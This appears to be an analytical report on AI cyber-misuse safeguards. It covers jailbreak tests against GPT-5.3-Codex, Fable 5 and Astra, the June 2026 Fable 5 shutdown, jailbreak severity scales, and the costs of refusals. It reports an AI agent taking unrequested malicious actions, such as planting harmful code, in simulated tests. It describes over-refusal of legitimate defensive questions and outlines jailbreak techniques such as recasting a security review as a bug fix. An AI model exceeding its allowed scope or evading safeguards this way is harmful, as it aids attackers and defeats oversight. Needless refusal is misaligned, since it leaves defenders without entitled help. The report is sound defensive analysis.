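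The UK's AI Security Institute found more serious failures. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

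Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. The difference in results between the two sets of instructions still suggests that approved users can prevent most violations by stating the limits explicitly. But a failure rate of 0.4% would mean about four violations per 1,000 such tasks, so an agent with access to live systems also needs controls that work when it ignores its instructions.

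## How well do the safeguards withstand jailbreaks?

People who can't get trusted access may use a jailbreak to try to get the same help. The UK's AI Security Institute built universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in about ten and six hours, respectively. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra have held up better, but the institute had partial success with Fable 5, and OpenAI found new jailbreaks for Astra in its own tests.

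### How the tests work

A developer usually gives testers a model with safeguards and a list of requests it should refuse, then counts how many of those requests the testers can get it to fulfil. Human testers may earn an hourly fee or a reward for each success. Developers also use AI models as testers.

The choice of test requests matters because a model may fail at a task simply because it is too hard. Anthropic used tasks that its weaker models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so if Fable 5 failed at one, its safeguards were probably the cause. A jailbreak can also make a model less capable. When OpenAI rates a cyber jailbreak for Astra, it first measures how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks, then uses the ExploitBench test to measure how much of the model's hacking skill remains.

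Universal jailbreaks are the most dangerous kind because an attack has many steps. An intruder who wants a company's customer records has to find a flaw, exploit it, move through the network and copy the data. If each jailbreak works on only one task, the intruder needs a new one for each step, whereas a universal jailbreak works for every step and again on the next victim. Anthropic therefore treats breadth as one factor that makes a jailbreak more severe.

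Results also depend heavily on test conditions. A skilled team may quickly find a jailbreak that a weaker team never finds, and any team does better with more time and attempts. Some tests cover only the model, while others include the monitor, which may stop an attack that works on the model.

### What testers found in GPT-5.3-Codex

Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI ran two campaigns against its reasoning monitor, the system that decides which content to block. It attached the monitor to slightly older models, first GPT-5.2 Thinking and later GPT-5.2-Codex.

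In the first campaign, testers received six forbidden requests and looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all six. They spent 1,375 hours and made 21 submissions. Six were universal jailbreaks, and another 14 worked on at least four of the requests. Testers spent an average of about 230 hours per universal jailbreak, but results varied widely between groups. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported no universal jailbreaks.

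The second campaign looked for individual cases that the monitor had missed. It found 132 confirmed cases in 2,151 hours, or about one for every 16 hours of work. A single miss is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, but the misses were also much easier to find.

The UK institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor blocking both harmful actions and high-risk dual-use content. In about ten hours of manual work, its testers built a universal jailbreak that needed only one message from the user. The jailbreak's pass@200 score was 0.778, meaning that with up to 200 attempts at each request, it would work at least once for about 78% of the requests in OpenAI's test set.

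It doesn't mean that 78% of attempts worked. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A score of 78% with 200 attempts per request is compatible with a jailbreak that rarely works, because a chance of success per attempt (*p*) of only 0.75% is enough to reach it. The real chance probably varied between requests, so that some worked quickly and others never did.

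### Why OpenAI released the model anyway

OpenAI decided these results were no reason to delay the release. It argued that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used one, and that it could quickly patch any jailbreak that became public.

The first claim is true for most people but not for experts. Ten hours is little more than a working day, and at least one hacktivist's campaign in 2026 lasted a month. The institute's testers are unusually skilled, but once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy or buy it.

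Catching attackers afterwards depends partly on the component that the jailbreak has just beaten. OpenAI begins its deeper analysis of a Codex account when the reasoning monitor flags a session, so a jailbreak that fools the monitor may also keep the account out of sight. Failed attempts can still give the attacker away, though, and the institute's jailbreak may have needed many. Suppose each attempt has a 0.75% chance of working, and each failure has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of leading to a ban. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is then:

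0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.9925 × 0.05) ≈ 13%

This is far below 78%, so account-level enforcement could make a weak jailbreak much less useful. But an attacker who can open 11 accounts gets back to nearly 80%. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

Quick repairs help only against jailbreaks that OpenAI knows about, and attackers have reason to keep theirs secret. It can also be hard to confirm that a repair worked. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent sessions, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

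There is better evidence that OpenAI's fixes last. In September, OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards, and none produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. Systematic variations on known attacks also failed.

### Do the layers fail together?

OpenAI's three reasons are all part of a broader argument for layered defences, which is that an attacker has to beat every layer. Suppose a model wrongly helps with 10% of disguised requests and its monitor misses 20% of them. If the two make mistakes independently, only 2% of the requests get past both.

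But the same disguise may get a request past both layers. If the monitor misses 80% of the requests that get past the model, 8% get through, four times as many. People searching for a jailbreak look for such disguises, so multiplying the layers' error rates gives a better estimate for careless attackers than for determined ones. Developers can try to make the layers less likely to miss the same requests. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its biology classifiers for this reason.

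The layered safeguards gave GPT-5.3-Codex some protection, but much less against experts than OpenAI's argument implies. A stronger reason for releasing the model was that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had High cyber capability, so even a successful jailbreak might have added little to what a skilled attacker could already do. That reason doesn't apply to Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical.

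### Fable 5's bug bounty and outside tests

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before attackers use them at scale.

These are the main results that the company had when it launched the model in June 2026:

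| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
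| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | An exploit for a flaw in Firefox, and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | The classifiers | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of short tasks completed |

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that time seems to have gone into the public competition, which used Opus 4.8. The figures work out to an average of one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick variations on an idea. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

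The UK institute made more progress in a few days than the bounty's participants did in 1,000 hours. It combined manual and automated methods and involved cybersecurity experts, which suggests skill and tools matter more than total hours. However, it couldn't reliably get Fable 5 to complete long tasks, and it was still working on that when the model launched.

This looks better than GPT-5.5's result, where the institute's jailbreak also worked in long sessions. But the institute warned against directly comparing its Fable 5 results with its tests of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

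Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). This fits the institute's findings if a universal jailbreak has to work on long tasks, as Anthropic specified in its launch announcement. But a jailbreak that only gets answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws could still help an attacker who can do the rest alone.

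Another of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute got past the same safeguards within hours, so resistance to public jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. In a harder test, Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which the institute had published in February. Trajectory Labs got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

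Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker show improvement most clearly because they used the same tasks for several models. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. However, Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated testers. If those attacks resembled the ones in this test, the 5% result overstates how well Fable 5 would withstand an unfamiliar attacker.

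Claims of new jailbreaks followed the launch, including one from Amazon's researchers in June. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic responded to another researcher's claim by concluding that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only general, public information. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. Outsiders can't check that review, and a jailbreak that evaded the classifiers might also be hard for Anthropic to find.

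### Why Astra's 91.5% is hard to interpret

Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). Chance doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI tested the models without the monitors that protect them in normal use.

The prompts favour the newer model, though, because OpenAI had AI attackers write them to defeat earlier models. Suppose two equally robust models each comply with a random 10% of 1,000 prompts. If a developer then tests both on only the 100 prompts that worked on the older model, the older model will refuse none and the newer one will refuse about 90.

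OpenAI's prompts were less one-sided than this, since Sol still refused most of the cyber ones. The effect may be larger in biology, where Sol refused only 10.3% of the jailbreaks for severe requests, despite scoring 0.943 for safety on severe requests in OpenAI's separate biology test.

Astra's lead in OpenAI's longer jailbreak tests is stronger evidence of real improvement, because there unfamiliar attackers were adapting to Astra's own replies.

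A model can also score well by refusing too many requests. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may arise because it tends to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

Even if 91.5% were Astra's true refusal rate, refusals alone wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. Someone who tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The tests of Astra together with its monitors therefore matter more than its refusal rate.

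In those tests, OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 A100-hours, equal to running one of these older Nvidia chips for about 23 years. The attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies.

Four private testing firms had less access, although they could see which layer had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for getting the model to do forbidden work without making it less capable. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the firms spent, so their result is hard to compare with the 1,375 hours of testing on GPT-5.3-Codex. Real attackers can't see inside the safeguards as OpenAI can, but they can keep trying as long as the model is available.

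### What is known about the newest models

Independent evidence is thinner for models released since the summer. The UK institute's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no test of the misuse safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. Its September study of Astra examined harmful actions the model took without being asked, rather than jailbreaks.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has published little on how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks either. It had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI describes only CAISI's tests of the model's hacking ability, in which the centre used the model to find new bugs in open- and closed-source software.

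The results for Fable 5 may not apply to its successors, because Anthropic has changed which requests it blocks. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, so an attacker no longer needs a jailbreak for that step. Fable 5.2 also blocks far fewer requests. Anthropic believes its safeguards are as strong as before, but no published outside test seems to confirm this.

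## Why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline, and how severe was the jailbreak?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak. The public evidence suggests the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get from weaker models, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic and from one outside expert who read Amazon's report.

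### From launch to return

Anthropic's announcements document the main events. Details of the hours before the shutdown come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies heavily on unnamed officials and company insiders.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners | Anthropic |
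| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about its report | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Unnamed official |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |
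| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

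Americans could still have used Fable 5 legally, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed such checks.

The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer restrictions and didn't need a jailbreak. Some organisations using it to secure critical software therefore lost access for at least two weeks.

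### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak, according to Fortune (2026), which interviewed more than half a dozen people involved. The administration then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. President Trump approved the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often ask it about security risks.

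Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to damage the company. Axios' sources say at least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic before the government acted, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had been the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's side publicly the next day. He wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the government imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

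People close to Anthropic describe a much more sudden demand. One told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat. Another told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials several times about the planned release and that they had not objected.

These accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic received, and no public document settles the question. Anthropic left the model online until the letter arrived, which fits Sacks's account. But the company didn't announce a repair until the end of June, so a demand to fix the jailbreak within 90 minutes would in practice have meant withdrawing the model.

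### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. She told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

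The change of wording worked because a repair reveals much of what a security review would. A patch shows where the flaw is, and a good test of the patch has to trigger it. Moussouris took this to mean that the researchers had made an ordinary defensive request and that Fable 5 had done what defenders need it to do.

Anthropic agreed that the work was routine, but said that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and GPT-5.4, an older model from OpenAI. All eight produced the same demonstration. Several weaker models also found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

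Moussouris's assessment has some weight as a check on Anthropic's because she serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee and her description is specific enough for Amazon or the government to correct if it is wrong. However, Anthropic chose her, and she had long criticised export controls on security tools. She had helped to renegotiate an international agreement whose 2013 controls on "intrusion software" accidentally covered work such as reporting vulnerabilities.

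### How strong was the government's case?

The officials worried most about what else the jailbreak might unlock. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass Mythos' level. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a way past Fable's safeguards could in principle give the public access to Mythos' cyberattack capabilities.

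Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only partly addresses this concern. It shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not that the technique works only on such flaws. If an attacker had asked Fable 5 to fix a well-protected browser, and the model had patched a zero-day that no other public model could find, the patch would have revealed where the flaw was. The researchers' tests, as Moussouris describes them, used only known and planted flaws, so they couldn't show whether this would happen.

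A temporary shutdown can also be a reasonable precaution while experts investigate, because a successful attack can't be undone. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and called the company "overly confident".

The way the government intervened is harder to defend. The order covered only foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could still have used the jailbreak. The letter also contained no technical details. In its statement, Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

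*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. It blames the crisis largely on the lack of an established process for assessing jailbreaks. This seems right, because the two sides were still disputing the jailbreak's severity two weeks after the shutdown.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique, which blocked it in over 99% of cases in the company's tests. Anthropic says the model might reveal some information in the remaining cases, but not enough to help an attacker.

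The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a new variation. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't say that in its announcement.

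If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, the emergency order is harder to justify. But the jailbreak could still have been serious, because strong safeguards can have gaps.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit demonstration, so a user could still get roughly what the Amazon researchers got unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The classifier is more useful against the larger risk that officials feared, because it stops the user from drawing on Fable 5's greater skill.

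The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that Anthropic couldn't stop the technique without making the model worse at finding bugs and testing patches. She later wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually large safety margin, and the new classifier widened it.

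### Anthropic's severity scale

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because developers and governments had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic cited the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, as an example of the kind of standard AI lacked. In early July, the company published a draft of its own Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

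Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores to get an initial level:

| Measure | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or models can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
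| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills, so a jailbreak can score high on the first and low on the second. For example, it might produce an exploit that impresses professional hackers but work only when an expert in prompting uses it.

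Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step tripled the seriousness, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. An example of CJS-0 is a jailbreak that produces a harmless demonstration attack found in common tutorials.

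Anthropic can raise the initial level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but can't lower it. It might raise the level if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical zero-day in widely used software, if nobody could repair the weakness soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, its initial level is CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have given an attacker a large capability gain.

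The same jailbreak rates CJS-0 today because scanners already detect the flaw, and it would do so even if the prompt were public and worked every time. The severity of a particular output can therefore fall to zero without the developer fixing anything, because other tools can now detect the same flaw.

### How would the Amazon jailbreak score?

The public facts allow a rough estimate:

| Measure | Evidence | Likely score |
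|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several known or planted flaws, with one exploit demonstration | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | The requests were simple, but making the test scripts took several manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | Programmers make similar requests every day | High |

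The estimate is CJS-0 because capability gain was scored zero. Anthropic had made a similar assessment before it published the scale, describing the jailbreaks reported by then as minor.

This result depends almost entirely on the judgement that the capability gain was zero. If the gain were slightly higher, the other three scores would count, and the high score for discoverability could raise the jailbreak's severity rating. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, but not whether they took longer or made more mistakes. If Fable 5 was much faster, an attacker with thousands of programs to search would benefit from using it.

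The score could also rise if someone showed that the technique works on difficult, unknown flaws. CJS-0 is therefore a fair rating for what the researchers demonstrated, but it may be too low for the technique.

The discoverability score is also debatable. Amazon seems to have reported its technique privately, which would normally lower the score. But the dispute made the general idea public within days, and it was simple enough for others to think of anyway. A government that reacts publicly to a secret jailbreak can make it more severe by drawing attention to it.

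### Should a developer design the scale?

Anthropic has a commercial interest in low severity ratings for jailbreaks of its models, because they can help keep a product on sale. It published its draft severity scale just after a dispute in which its main defence was that weaker models could do the same thing, and the scale gives that defence decisive weight.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale will lack credibility if the companies it applies to own it, just as ratings of software flaws would if vendors controlled them. Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon's involvement provides some balance, since its researchers reported the jailbreak. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell AI models or host them for customers, so they may share an interest in lenient ratings.

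The article suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance and is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of the scoring project, along with people from Anthropic, Google and several US government agencies.

A more technical objection is that the scale gives little weight to what the jailbroken model can access. The same technique is much more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's live servers than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a similar weakness, because its base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US government's cybersecurity agency no longer uses CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, and now uses a method that considers more of this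 context.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst thing an agent did on a scale from L0 to L6, using a record of its actions. At L0, the agent does only the user's harmless task or refuses a malicious instruction. In one L6 example, it sends private material to an outsider and then deletes the evidence. One defence that appeared to stop every attack still let an agent act outside its permitted area. This method suits incidents that have already happened, whereas Anthropic's scale also has to estimate what a newly reported jailbreak might allow.

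CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and rate its severity. They would consider how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people could use it, and whether it works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agent task. Anthropic's scale doesn't score the last of these separately.

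That last measure matters for coding agents. The UK's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions within hours but needed days to extend its jailbreak to longer agent tasks. A government process would also have required officials to test the Amazon technique on other models before deciding how to respond. However, a body that can restrict products has its own reasons to exaggerate a threat.

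The result also depends on what a scale is meant to measure. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 used by a bug bounty programme for AI models:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and *BM* is the share of tested models affected. *RT* measures how well the technique works across subjects, and *FD* measures how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on every tested model gets 4 points from *BV* and *BM* alone. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale if it produced only what attackers could already get. 0DIN's score gives more weight than Anthropic's to how widely safeguards fail and less to what attackers gain.

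The industry group MLCommons took a different approach in October with *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). It tests a model with ordinary prompts and again with jailbreak versions of them, then measures how much its safety declines. Both rounds use the same graders and cover the same kinds of harm, so any decline should come mainly from the jailbreaks. The benchmark could help buyers compare models, but it wouldn't help officials decide how urgently to respond to one new jailbreak.

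Anthropic's scale has made little visible progress since July. In late November, Anthropic still called it an "early draft" on its page, and there seems to be no final version. The company has opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

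### The government's role since June

A week before Fable 5's launch, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. Forrester describes the order's framework for sharing new models with the government before release as voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers against Anthropic. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because other companies would now avoid crossing the White House. An administration official said that any model at Mythos' level or above would need to go through the government.

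When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials would be able to test the models and their safeguards before broad release. The company also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

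Early testing could make another sudden shutdown less likely, but it might not have prevented the one in June. The US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials and developers also need to agree in advance on which findings would justify delaying or withdrawing a model.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the government soon reviewed OpenAI too, requiring a preview of GPT-5.6's abilities before the model's wider release in July. That month, the White House launched a clearinghouse to check reports of software flaws and decide which to fix first, according to Moussouris. The June order had provided for the clearinghouse, and Anthropic had promised to take part.

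Sacks nevertheless opposed a permanent regulator. He argued that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues of models awaiting approval (Fortune, August 2026). This is a real risk, but companies also face delays and uncertainty when officials intervene without published rules.

When the controls ended, Anthropic called for laws that would apply such rules equally to every developer of the most advanced models. It also promised to work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

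## What do the safeguards cost people doing legitimate work?

The safeguards slow legitimate users down and sometimes keep them from using the strongest model. Programmers who don't do security work may hardly notice them, but a penetration tester can run into them every day.

### Refusals, weaker answers and waiting

If a model refuses to help the maintainer of the image library, she has to rephrase her request, use another tool or do the work by hand. Falling back to a weaker model usually disrupts her work less, but only if she knows about the switch. Otherwise she may spend an afternoon looking for a mistake she made, when the stronger model would have solved the problem.

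When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic briefly hid a downgrade that could have had this effect on people who asked for help developing advanced AI models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. When Anthropic made the downgrade visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

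A single flag can also affect a whole account. In February, OpenAI rerouted some accounts' requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to another model. Users could regain access by joining trusted access, but OpenAI acknowledged that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests, rather than whole accounts, in most cases.

Applying for access takes time that a defender may not have. Even in its lowest tier, Anthropic aims for two days, which is too long when an attack takes three hours. Hugging Face's investigators had this problem in July and used an open-weight model instead.

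### One block late in a long task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade the image library on her company's website. The agent works for four hours and changes 200 files. Finally, it sends a malformed image to a test server to confirm that an old flaw is gone. The monitor misclassifies this as an unrequested attack.

When OpenAI's checks flag an action by GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the developer to review it. If this happens at 10 pm, after she has gone home, the agent waits until 9 am and she loses 11 hours. Through the API, the task stops, and she also loses the agent's four hours of work unless her software saved its progress. OpenAI warned before the launch that its checks might interrupt long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

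Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm because each step can trigger one. If a monitor wrongly stopped 0.1% of harmless steps (an invented figure), a 20-step task would have a 2% chance of interruption and a 500-step task would have a 39% chance. In practice, false alarms cluster around security-related steps, so many long tasks have a lower risk than this and some have a much higher one.

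### Why the 5% average says little about security work

Anthropic reported a fallback rate of under 5% at launch, but Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that security teams' sessions aren't representative of the ones behind that figure.

The overall fallback rate could be low even if security professionals trigger fallbacks often. As a hypothetical example, suppose they account for 20 of 1,000 sessions, and fallbacks occur in 15 of those 20 and in 25 of the other 980. The overall rate would be 4%, but the rate would be 75% for security professionals and under 3% for everyone else.

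Comparing the same model under different safeguards gives a better measure of their effect on legitimate work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Fable's score was about one-twelfth lower, even though a weaker model took over when the safeguards intervened. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, so part of the gap may be chance.

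### What studies of refusals found

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 questions that student teams put to AI models during a college competition, while defending live systems against professional attackers. Every question came from a defender, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate also varied widely by task:

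| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Mentioning permission didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of the questions that mentioned authorisation, the competition or the user's defensive role, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they wanted something risky, so the researchers removed those words and asked again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They don't report repeating the refused questions unchanged, so some of the drop may have come from models answering differently on a second try.

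The researchers counted refusals with software that looked for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%, so the researchers call their rates upper bounds. But the software labelled only 12.2% of the full set as refusals, so the sample must have contained an unusually large share of them. The software and the reviewers agreed on 80% of the sample, so the software wrongly counted about 35 answers as refusals and missed about 5. If it is wrong equally often in the full set, both about answers it labels as refusals and about those it doesn't, the mistakes nearly cancel out and the true rate is still about 12%. A more serious limitation is that all three models date from 2024.

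Refusal counts can also mistakenly include technical failures. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that Claude refused 42% of the time, because overloaded servers had caused the failures. The corrected study found no lasting refusals in 400 simulated penetration tests with four models, although its software could restate the authorisation once near the start. Claiming permission therefore seems to help in some settings and hurt in others.

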